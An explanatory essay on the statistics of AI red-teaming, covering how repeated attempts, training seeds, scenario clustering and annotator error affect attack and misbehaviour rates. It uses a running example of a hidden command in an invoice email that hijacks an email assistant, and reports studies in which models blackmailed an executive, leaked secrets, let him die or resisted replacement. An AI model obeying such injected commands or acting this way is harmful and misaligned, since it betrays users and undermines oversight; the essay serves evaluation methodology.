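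Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so each user's answer depends a little on how busy the server is. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the server took 42 seconds with the rewritten calculations for a job that normally takes 26.

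Larsen found that this matters much more for some models than for others. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. Most differences in wording didn't change the verdict. Some verdicts changed because the AI judge was inconsistent. For nine Qwen requests, it gave different labels to five identical texts.

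Ten attempts at temperature zero may therefore provide little more information than one. On a perfectly repeatable system, *p* is either 0 or 100%, and the first attempt shows which. That result applies to the most likely response and is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on users whose assistant runs at a higher temperature.

To see how far a tester can trust a single attempt, Larsen also compared the verdict on one Llama 3.1 8B response with the majority verdict over all five seeds at the same temperature. He then compared the majority verdict on three responses with that same five-seed majority.

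| Temperature | One response matches the majority of five | Majority of three matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When Larsen pooled all four temperatures, one response matched the majority of 20 responses for 92.5% of requests, three matched it for 95.1%, and ten for 97.8%. He recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and more at higher temperatures.

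These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because the single response is one of the five that determine the majority. If the model answered a request by tossing a fair coin, a single response would still match the majority 69% of the time on average, even though neither answer is more likely. The percentages are also averages, so they don't show how reliable one attempt is in an unsteady scenario like the invoice. If the invoice's true rate is 80%, a single attempt gives the majority verdict 80% of the time, and the majority of three attempts gives it 90% of the time. A majority verdict is enough only for sorting requests into safe and unsafe, because it discards the rate.

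The exact rate matters less if the attacker can try again. If the hidden command works 49% of the time, the bottom of the Wilson interval, there is an 87% chance that at least one of three copies of the invoice will succeed. If it works 94% of the time, three copies will almost certainly be enough. Larsen found 454 combinations of request and model in which the model complied fully at least once. For half of them, he estimated that an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average.

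### Training the model again

A different training seed produces a different model with its own attack success rate. Most people who test a commercial assistant can ignore this, because every customer uses the same trained model and they want to know that model's rate. It matters for claims about the effects of training, such as "training on this data makes models unsafe" or "our safety training stops hidden commands". These claims cover all the models that the same training could have produced, and testing one model gives a sample of only one.

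Fraser and colleagues studied what happens when users fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless sets of instructions, repeating each run five times with different seeds. They then gave every version 440 harmful requests and counted how many it fulfilled. The gap between seeds was widest for a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through one of the datasets. It fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

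That gap reflects chance in sampling as well as in training. But with 440 requests, sampling should contribute a standard error of two points at most, so five equally harmful models would typically span less than five points. Fraser and colleagues presented the gap as their most extreme case, and results varied less between seeds in the other cases. Their main finding, that fine-tuning on harmless data made the models fulfil substantially more harmful requests, held for every seed.

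In a much larger experiment, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch. A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text (*pretraining*), then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones (*post-training*). They used 25 mixtures of pretraining text, with three pretraining seeds for each mixture and two post-training seeds for each pretrained model, which gave them 150 models with a billion parameters each. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used an automated judge to count how often each model failed to refuse.

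A single model's average failure rate was an imprecise measure of its pretraining text, with a standard error of 3.44 points. The 25 mixtures differed by about that much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing one model from each of two mixtures would have ranked the mixtures in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

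The differences were larger for individual prompts, which are the closest thing in the study to the email test. Chang and colleagues selected the prompts that worked on one model at least nine times in ten. Another model from the same pretraining run, with only a new post-training seed, was equally vulnerable to 75% of them, while a model from a new pretraining run on the same text was equally vulnerable to 60.9%. Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, since a prompt that just reaches nine in ten with one model can easily fall just short with another. That would affect both comparisons, though, so most of the 14-point difference between them should come from the new pretraining run.

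The ranking of attacks was even less stable. HarmBench, a set of jailbreak tests, includes 91 templates that an attacker can wrap around a harmful request. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on another model from the same pretraining run 67% of the time, but on a model from a new pretraining run only 27% of the time.

Pretraining a model again from the same seed can change which prompts get past it. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, on the same data in the same order. They then measured the correlation between models in which prompts got past them, where 1 is a perfect match. Models that shared a pretraining run scored 0.985, and models from different seeds scored 0.814. The repeats with an identical seed scored 0.844, barely higher than different seeds. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and over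 a long training run the tiny differences add up to a different model.

These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has done the same with a frontier model. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models, each taking about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip. Still, the differences between runs were about as large at 300 million parameters as at one billion, if anything slightly larger.

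The effect of the training seed can vary even within one study. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested whether unsafe images in the training data make an image generator produce more unsafe images. It compared models trained on data with 1.21% unsafe images to models trained on data with none, using five training seeds for each dataset and five generation seeds for each model. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variation in the rate of unsafe output among models trained with unsafe images. Among models trained without them, it accounted for 55%, mostly because two of the five were safer than the rest. A researcher who trained only one model on the data without unsafe images could not have known whether it was one of the safer ones.

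The reported rate of unsafe pictures is 16.7% to 18.8% for the cleaned data and 21.5% to 22.1% for the original. These ranges are too narrow because their calculation assumes that the 25 measurements in each group are independent, when they come from only five models. Accounting for this would widen the range for the cleaned data to roughly 15% to 20%. The gap between the groups would probably remain, but training only one model on each dataset would not have been enough to show it.

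Repeating the training is expensive, and many safety studies skip it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. It used one training seed for each of the 104 combinations of eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. The paper acknowledges that its error bars therefore cover variation in the test data but not between training runs.

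### What the interval takes for granted

For the email test, the Wilson interval of 49% to 94% is correct only if the ten attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success. For example, the company must not have updated the assistant halfway through, and nothing can have carried over from one attempt to the next.

The interval also assumes that the tester did not choose which result to report after seeing the results. Suppose the tester wrote five versions of the invoice, ran each ten times and reported the one that did best. If every version really works half the time, at least one of the five will succeed eight or more times out of ten in about a quarter of such tests. The interval around a reported rate of 80% would barely include the true value of 50%. To get an unbiased estimate for the winning version, the tester can run it again with new seeds and report only the new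 attempts.

The formula also doesn't account for labeling errors. The colleague who counts only sent emails gets six successes out of ten, for a Wilson interval of 31% to 83%. Neither person's interval includes the uncertainty about who is applying the right rule, and more attempts would not reduce that uncertainty.

More attempts narrow the interval. After 800 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from 77% to 82%, but it would still apply only to this one invoice.

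## What does one scenario say about other scenarios?

The company behind the email assistant has little reason to care about one particular invoice, because real attackers will write their own emails. Suppose the tester writes nine more scenarios, such as a delivery notice, a job application and a calendar invitation, each with a hidden command. Running all ten scenarios ten times gives 100 attempts. Running the invoice scenario 100 times would give the same number with much less work.

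How much worse the shortcut is depends on how much the success rate varies between emails. If the assistant obeys every email 80% of the time, the two tests are equally informative, because it doesn't matter which email the tester uses. But suppose it always obeys eight of the ten emails and never obeys the other two. Repeating an email then adds no information, so the 100 attempts spread over ten emails amount to ten observations, and the 100 attempts at the invoice amount to one. The invoice test would give a rate of either 100% or 0%, with a narrow interval around it, even though the average over the ten emails is 80%.

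Statisticians use the word *cluster* for a group of observations that resemble each other because they share a source. Pupils in the same class form a cluster, and so do attempts at the same scenario.

### What a repeated attempt is worth

Give each scenario $i$ its own success rate $p_i$. Over all the scenarios the company cares about, these rates have a mean $\mu$, which is what the company wants to know, and a variance $\sigma_b^2$ (the *b* stands for "between scenarios"). A single label from a randomly chosen scenario has a total variance of $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, like any yes-or-no outcome. Part of that comes from which scenario the tester happened to pick, and the rest from luck in the attempt itself. The *intraclass correlation* is the first part as a share of the total:

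$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The intraclass correlation is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and 1 if the attack always works in some scenarios and never works in the others. The next step relies on the fact that it is also the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario.

Suppose the tester makes $m$ attempts at one scenario and adds up the labels. The variance of the sum consists of $m$ separate variances plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of attempts. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the success rate:

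$$\text{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $m$ independent attempts, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the variance is because of the clustering. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

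The denominator equals $m\rho + (1-\rho)$, which is at least $m\rho$. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed $m/(m\rho) = 1/\rho$, no matter how many attempts the tester makes.

| Intraclass correlation | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

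The correlation of 1/3 follows from the uniform prior used for the Bayesian interval. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally common among scenarios, the rates have a variance of 1/12, the total variance is 1/4, and the ratio is 1/3. A scenario would then never provide more information than three independent observations. If rates cluster near 0 and 100%, as Larsen's repeated requests suggest, the correlation is higher and a scenario provides even less.

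In the email test, a correlation of 1/3 makes ten attempts equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. With an 80% success rate, the Wilson formula then gives an interval of 26% to 98% for emails in general, compared with 49% to 94% for the invoice alone. This calculation is rough because the formula wasn't designed for 2.5 attempts. With 800 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval for the invoice shrinks to 77% to 82%, but the interval for emails in general only narrows to 29% to 98%.

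Spreading the attempts across scenarios helps far more. With the same correlation, 100 attempts at one scenario give as much information as 2.9 independent observations, ten attempts at each of ten scenarios give as much as 25, and one attempt at each of 100 scenarios gives as much as 100.

Even for the same invoice and assistant, the correlation depends on which scenarios the claim is about. Invoices that differ only in the supplier's name probably have similar success rates, so testing one tells us a lot about the rest. Success rates will vary much more across hidden commands in any kind of document, in any language and for any purpose. A tester with one scenario can therefore make the claim safer by making it narrower. This also assumes that the scenario was drawn at random from the group, which is generous because testers tend to keep the scenarios where the attack works.

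### Leaves, words and hospitals

Other fields made this mistake for decades before it had a name. In ecology, Hurlbert (1984) named it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In one of his examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster in shallow or deep water. The ecologist puts eight bags of leaves in one spot at a depth of one metre and eight in one spot at ten metres, then compares them a month later. A significant difference shows that the two spots differ. But two spots at the same depth might differ just as much, and the ecologist can't tell from bags lying side by side. To learn about depth, the ecologist needs several spots at each depth.

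Hurlbert reviewed 176 published experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests to draw conclusions. Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of Experiments in Ecology*, objected that a strict rule would discourage experiments on whole lakes and landscapes, which are too big to repeat, and argued that a single large experiment can still test a theory's prediction. That seems right when the theory predicts something specific that would otherwise be unlikely. Similarly, one scenario can be enough for a red teamer who only wants to know whether the attack can work, but not for estimating its success rate across all emails.

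Psychologists made the same mistake with words. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds the verbs slower. The usual analysis tested whether other people would show the same difference with those 40 words, but not whether other nouns and verbs would show it. The experimenter may have picked some unusually difficult verbs. Clark (1973) called this *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, because the analysis treats the chosen words as if they were the whole language. He reanalysed a well-known series of studies on how people store the meanings of words and concluded that they gave no reliable evidence for most of their main claims.

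Clark's remedy has the same ceiling as the effective sample size. An *F* statistic compares the difference between conditions with the noise around it. The experimenter calculates one *F* with people as the source of noise ($F_1$) and another with words as the source ($F_2$), then combines them:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

The combined statistic is always smaller than either $F_1$ or $F_2$. Testing thousands of people makes $F_1$ very large, but the combined statistic then only approaches $F_2$, which depends on the words. Critics objected that nobody draws test words at random from a language, so it isn't clear what population the formula refers to. The same objection applies to scenarios that a tester made up, but it is a weak reason to return to the old analysis, which ignores words outside the test.

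Almost forty years later, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) made the same point to social psychologists in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*. In their typical experiment, people react to photographs of faces from two groups. With a handful of photographs per group, the two sets will differ a little by accident, perhaps because one includes a friendlier face. Recruiting more participants makes this worse, because a large enough sample will turn any accidental difference between the photographs into a statistically significant difference between the groups.

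In medicine, the problem arises in *cluster trials*, which assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. Suppose one hospital introduces a handwashing programme and another doesn't. If the first has fewer infections, the reason could be the programme, a newer building or healthier patients, and adding another thousand patients at each hospital wouldn't help to tell these apart. CONSORT, the main standard for reporting medical trials, has an extension for cluster trials, the *Consort 2010 statement*, which excludes trials with one cluster per arm. It advises researchers to avoid them because they "cannot give a valid analysis", as the effect of the treatment is completely mixed up with the effect of the cluster. It also repeats a recommendation of at least four clusters per arm.

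Researchers have often analysed patients as if they were independent, even in trials with several clusters. One review of 51 cluster trials in sub-Saharan Africa found that only 19 accounted for clustering in the analysis.

The email test has no second arm, so it avoids the problem of comparing two hospitals. But it has only one cluster, and variation between clusters can't be measured from one cluster. The usual estimate of that variance divides by the number of clusters minus one, which here is zero.

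### Trials on one patient

A medical trial can use a sample of one when the question is whether a treatment helps that particular patient. For example, a patient with chronic pain takes a pill for two weeks and a dummy pill for two weeks, in random order and without knowing which is which, then repeats the pair of periods several times. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues (1986) proposed such trials for everyday medical decisions in *Determining Optimal Therapy*. If the real pill had no effect, the probability that it would give the better two weeks in each of five pairs would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

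In a single-patient trial of a pill, all the data come from one person, but this isn't pseudoreplication, because the question is about that person. The patient is the whole population, so every repetition adds information about it. The trial gives little evidence about whether the pill would help the next patient. A doctor who wants to know that has to run the same trial on many patients and treat each patient as a cluster.

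The design also needs a stable illness and a drug that wears off quickly, or one period will affect the next. Repeated attempts with a language model usually meet these conditions more easily than patients do.

Some questions about an AI system are about one scenario. If criminals have found an invoice that works and are sending the same text to thousands of companies, a company that uses the assistant wants to know how often that invoice will succeed. Eight successes in ten attempts give a direct estimate, and another 90 attempts would make it considerably more precise. Repeated attempts at one scenario are also useful to an engineer who wants to check that a patch has stopped a known attack. The problem arises only when someone uses the number to describe how the assistant handles hidden commands in general.

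### Ten templates instead of a hundred

The design effect is a theoretical result, and real scenarios might not be as alike within clusters as in the more pessimistic rows of the table. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against test results from language models. One of the tests was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates, which are word problems with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template produces many variants.

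Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then calculated its score on samples of 100. Every sample had the same mix of difficulty, but the number of templates varied. Qiu drew 1,000 samples for each number of templates to measure how much the score depended on which problems were drawn.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often the ordinary 95% interval is right |
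|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval, which treats all 100 problems as independent, was between 13 and 14 points wide in every row. A reader could not tell from the reported result that the interval in the last row is wrong about half the time. Qiu points out that with ten templates, a gap of ten points or more between two systems can be noise.

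Qiu estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for these problems, so a model that can solve one variant of a template can usually solve the others. With a correlation this high, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The correlation was much lower in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used published results from 129 AI systems and found that, for a typical system, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. At that level, a project would provide as much information as up to about 27 independent tasks, so the effect of clustering is not always severe. But two programming tasks from the same project can have very little in common, whereas two attempts at the same invoice differ only in the random draws. The correlation for the invoice is therefore probably closer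 to that of the maths templates, or even higher.

A tester might hope to get the extra uncertainty out of the data with the bootstrap. For clustered data, the right version resamples whole clusters instead of single tasks. Qiu tried this on sets of 40 programming tasks:

| Projects × tasks | How often the interval from resampling projects is right |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
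| 1 × 40 | 0% |

With one project, every bootstrap resample contains the same project with the same 40 results, so the interval has zero width and never contains the true value. The cruder method of treating the 40 tasks as independent gave an interval that contained the true value 83% of the time.

Using a correlation from outside the test did work. Qiu took it from the results of ten other systems, used it to calculate the design effect, and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of that effect. The intervals were then right about 94% to 95% of the time, even with a single project. A red teamer could similarly borrow a correlation from earlier tests that used many scenarios, but those tests would have to be similar to the new one. Qiu stresses that the correlation is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. In the maths test, estimates based on fewer than about 15 original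 questions were also much less reliable.

Qiu also shows that the textbook formula can be noticeably off when a test uses a large share of the available sources. The formula predicted that scores from ten templates would have 2.8 times the standard deviation of scores from 100 templates, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The ratio was higher because a draw of 100 templates covered much of the pool of 250, which made its score unusually steady. The formula should hold for attack scenarios, where the pool of possible emails is practically endless.

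### Three harms, one scenario each

There is less evidence on scenarios for misbehaviour than on maths templates. Some of it comes from the 2026 LessWrong retest of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, which covered 22 models, with 100 runs per condition at temperature 1 and GPT-4o as the judge. It also ran ten of the models through Anthropic's two companion scenarios. In one, a competitor asks the AI for confidential documents. In the other, the executive who plans to replace the AI is trapped in an overheating server room, and the AI can cancel the call to the emergency services.

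Ministral 8B, a small model, blackmailed in 18% of runs, leaked in 98% and let the executive die in 16%. Pooling all 300 runs gives a misbehaviour rate of 44%, with an ordinary interval of about 38% to 50%. But if the question is how Ministral behaves in scenarios of this kind, there are three observations, one per scenario. The standard deviation of 18, 98 and 16 is 46.8 points. With three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself a rough guess:

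$$44 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{46.8}{\sqrt{3}} = 44 \pm 116.$$

The interval runs from −72% to 160%, so it excludes no possible rate. It extends past 0 and 100% because the formula doesn't restrict rates to that range. Doing the calculation with log-odds keeps the interval within those limits, but it still runs from 0.05% to 99.97%, which is no more useful.

| Model | Blackmail | Leak | Let the executive die | Mean and 95% interval |
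|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 98% | 16% | 44 ± 116 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% | 64 ± 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% | 20 ± 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% | 81 ± 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% | 93 ± 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% | 97 ± 8 |

The last two rows look different. DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved almost every time in all three scenarios, and even three observations are enough to conclude that its average is high. Whether one scenario predicts another evidently depends on the model. Someone who had tested only blackmail would have been roughly right about DeepSeek V3.2 and badly wrong about Ministral, and could not have known from the blackmail rate alone whether it predicted the other scenarios.

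Even for DeepSeek V3.2, the narrow interval applies only to scenarios like these three. Anthropic's researchers wrote all of them for one study, with the same sort of fictional company and the same pressures on the AI.

The retest's write-up concludes that every model has its own pattern of weaknesses, resisting some harms better than others. The data can't really support that because there was only one scenario per harm, so the effect of the harm is completely mixed up with the effect of the scenario. CONSORT describes the same problem with hospitals. As the write-up acknowledges, the three scenarios also differ in their emails, characters, tools and judging instructions. Ministral may be especially prone to leaking secrets, or this scenario may have been unusually likely to elicit a leak. A second leak scenario would start to separate the two explanations.

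A few models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs in every scenario. That is a much better record than any in the table, but the rule for clean tests applies to scenarios as well as attempts. After three clean scenarios in a row, a model could still misbehave in up to $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%, of such scenarios. After one, the bound is 95%. More runs per scenario do not lower either bound.

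Later work suggests that the caution is justified. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure that a blackmail test does not measure. Frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find out why scenarios differ, researchers have to vary their features separately. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did this on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute (*Propensity Inference*, 2026). They built 11 environments in which a model could do something the people involved would disapprove of. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can wrongly mark a security alert about AI as spam.

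They then defined twelve features that they could change independently in nearly all the environments. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an AI pursuing its own ends, such as whether it had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with the company's, and whether it faced replacement. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to act independently. They drew the settings at random for every run and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, with GPT-5 as the judge.

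They fitted a model in which each feature adds something to the log-odds of misbehaviour:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}).$$

Here $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the features, the $c$ terms are their effects, and $b_{M,E}$ is a separate starting level for each combination of model and environment. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds.

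Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. The direction of some effects was consistent across environments. When a stated goal or a goal conflict made a clear difference, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects than goals did, and adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more but Meta's models misbehave less.

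Starting rates of misbehavior differed widely between environments. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of samples in one environment and 59% in another. In two environments about leaking information, it misbehaved once in nearly 3,000 samples, even though these shared a base scenario with the environment where it reached 89%. Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 0% to almost 100%. Rates could also differ between two scenarios about the same harm. Claude Opus 4.1 leaked information in 36% of samples in one of the leak environments and 2% in the other, and GPT-4.1 leaked in 37% and 6%. This is a good reason to doubt that a single leak scenario can measure how prone a model is to leaking.

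These figures also give a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation for this kind of test. Haiku 4.5's rates in the 11 environments have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 30 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, one environment gives about as much information as two independent observations, however many samples it contains. Pooling all 29,550 samples and treating them as independent gives a rate of 22%, plus or minus half a point. Treating the 11 environments as the observations gives 20%, plus or minus 20 points. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because several of the environments are variations on one another.

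Järviniemi and colleagues recognized this and gave less weight to environments that shared a base scenario. They also describe a better statistical model, which would correctly count a large sample from one environment as "only one data point" about a model's general sensitivity to a feature. They didn't use it because it would have needed many more environments than they could build. Designing scenarios in which all twelve features made sense was the hardest part of the work, much harder than running the models.

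As in most such tests, the researchers revised their environments until misbehaviour appeared, because the first versions produced almost none. They therefore trust the changes in the rates more than the rates themselves.

### Small changes to the blackmail scenario

Success rates can differ even between scenarios about the same company and the same crime. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on eight versions of the leak scenario, with no threat to replace the model. Each version gave the model a different goal and the company a plan that conflicted with that goal. With 100 samples per version, the leak rate was 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy, 57% when it was to serve American interests, 26% for safe and responsible AI, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first.

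Opus 4 leaked secrets a little more than half the time when its goal was American interests, the goal used in all the main experiments, but almost never when its goal was ethical principles. A study that tested only one goal could have reported either result. The rates for the eight goals average 35%, with a margin of error of about three points if the 800 samples are treated as independent, but about 24 points if each goal's rate is treated as one observation. The intraclass correlation is around 0.35, so even within a single scenario, changing the goal accounts for about a third of the variation.

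Removing the goal conflict from the blackmail scenario, so that the only pressure on the model was its coming replacement, lowered GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 80% to about zero. The same change lowered Opus 4's rate only from 96% to 86%. In the LessWrong experiments, three lines telling the model that all strategies were acceptable raised Ministral 8B's blackmail rate from 18% to 68%, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed at zero with or without them.

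Some changes to a scenario that look important have little effect. Thomson's *Prism* describes experiments that an AI agent designed and ran on the blackmail scenario with almost no human input. The agent looked at parts of the prompt that stay the same in every standard version of the test. One was a sentence praising the AI for working independently. Another told the AI to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, which sounds very much like an invitation to protect itself. With both removed, along with an instruction not to wait for confirmation, GPT-4.1 still used the executive's affair as leverage in 90% of runs, compared with 96% before.

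The removal did change *how* the model used the affair. Open threats fell from 30% of runs to 2%, and the model more often told a sympathetic colleague about the affair and asked them to pressure the executive. The scenario's standard scoring counts only direct pressure on the executive, so it would have shown a large drop in blackmail. This is one scenario and mostly one model, with 40 to 80 runs per version, but it is evidence that a rate can stay similar after some rewording. Some of the differences between versions in other studies may also come from the scoring.

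Others had already argued about that self-protection sentence. According to thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, one person's test suggested that the AI's self-preservation depended on it, but Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the original study, replied that the behaviour persists without it. Both may have been right. The blogger nostalgebraist made the scenario more realistic, for instance by having the company switch from Claude to a competitor's model and making the staff behave more professionally. Clear blackmail fell to one case in 30 runs (ten of which left out the affair), but Opus 4 still tried to undermine the switch in about half of them. Deleting the sentence from one of the rewritten versions ended the resistance in all ten runs, while deleting it from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The effect of a sentence, like the success rate, can differ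 between scenarios, so testing a wording change in one scenario gives only one observation of its effect.

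## What changes when one person judged the outcomes?

Every interval so far was calculated as if the tester's labels were correct. But the colleague who counts only sent emails, not drafts, found six successes instead of eight, and running more attempts or scenarios would not settle which of them is right.

Labels can go wrong through slips or through an annotator's personal threshold for counting a response as harmful. A slip is a mistake the annotator would correct on a second look, such as overlooking the last line of a long transcript.

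Slips go in both directions and partly cancel out, and chance variation in their number matters less as transcripts accumulate. But a threshold moves every borderline label the same way. If the assistant kept behaving as it did in the first ten attempts, after 1,000 attempts the tester would count about 800 successes and the colleague about 600. The Wilson intervals would be 77% to 82% for the tester and 57% to 63% for the colleague, so they wouldn't overlap even though both describe the same transcripts.

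### Correcting a rate for known errors

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They describe the test by its *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it detects, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. For an annotator, sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of true successes labeled "success", and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of true failures labeled "failure". The rule that the test is supposed to apply determines which outcomes are true successes and failures, so sensitivity and specificity are undefined until someone has chosen a rule.

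Success labels come partly from true successes that the annotator recognises and partly from true failures that the annotator mislabels. If the true rate is *p*, the expected attack success rate (ASR) is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = Se\cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Solving for *p* and putting in the observed rate gives an estimate of the true one:

$$p = \frac{\text{ASR} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Chouldechova and colleagues use the first equation for attack success rates.

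Suppose the tester's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The observed 80% then becomes

$$p = \frac{0.8 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.7}{0.8} = 87.5\%.$$

The corrected rate is higher because there are many more successes to miss than failures to mislabel. In 1,000 attempts with 875 true successes, this tester would miss about 88 successes and count about 12 failures as successes. Even purely random errors therefore pull the observed rate towards 50%, unless the true rate is already 50%. Running more attempts doesn't remove this bias, but the formula can if the tester knows how often the errors happen.

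When the behaviour is rare, the correction instead lowers the success rate and matters much more. Suppose an annotator labels 5% of attempts as successes, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and 4% of failures mislabelled as successes. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.04)/(0.9 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. In 1,000 attempts, about 40 of the 50 success labels would be wrong.

This estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate (1 − *Sp*):

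| False-positive rate | True rate behind an observed 5% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0% |

At a false-positive rate of 6%, the formula gives a negative number, so mistakes alone could explain all the success labels. Measuring a false-positive rate precisely enough to choose between these rows takes a lot of work. If an annotator mislabels four out of 100 known failures, the Wilson interval for the false-positive rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, and the true success rate could be anything from zero to 3.9%, before counting any uncertainty in the observed 5%.

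The correction also widens the interval around the rate, because it divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is less than 1. In the email test, the Wilson interval of 49% to 94% becomes 49% to 105%, so the true rate could be 100%. Even this wider interval assumes the tester knows both error rates exactly.

The same formula can correct for a difference in threshold. If the company's rule is that only sent emails count, the tester caught all six true successes but labelled two of the four failures as successes, for a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5. The corrected rate is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 60%, which is what the colleague found. But the specificity is 0.5 only because half of the failures in this scenario were drafts. In a scenario where the assistant either sends the email or ignores the command, the same tester would have a specificity of 1. An error rate measured on one set of transcripts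 can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the judge catches 76% of the successes and mislabels 16% of the failures for the first system, while for the second it catches 90% and mislabels 30%. The expected measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. A reader who saw only those two figures could not tell that the difference comes from the judging.

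They also describe a real case in which researchers' automated judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's ways of refusing as compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend that testers measure a judge's error rates separately for each system.

### Why one annotator can't have a kappa

Measuring an annotator's errors requires knowing the right answers. For the email assistant, the right answers are in the mail server's log. No log records whether a response was harmful, so researchers usually compare annotators with one another instead.

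The simplest comparison is the share of transcripts on which two annotators agree. This can look impressive for bad reasons, because two people who label almost everything "failure" will agree almost always, even if they label at random. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. His measure, *kappa*, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

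where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

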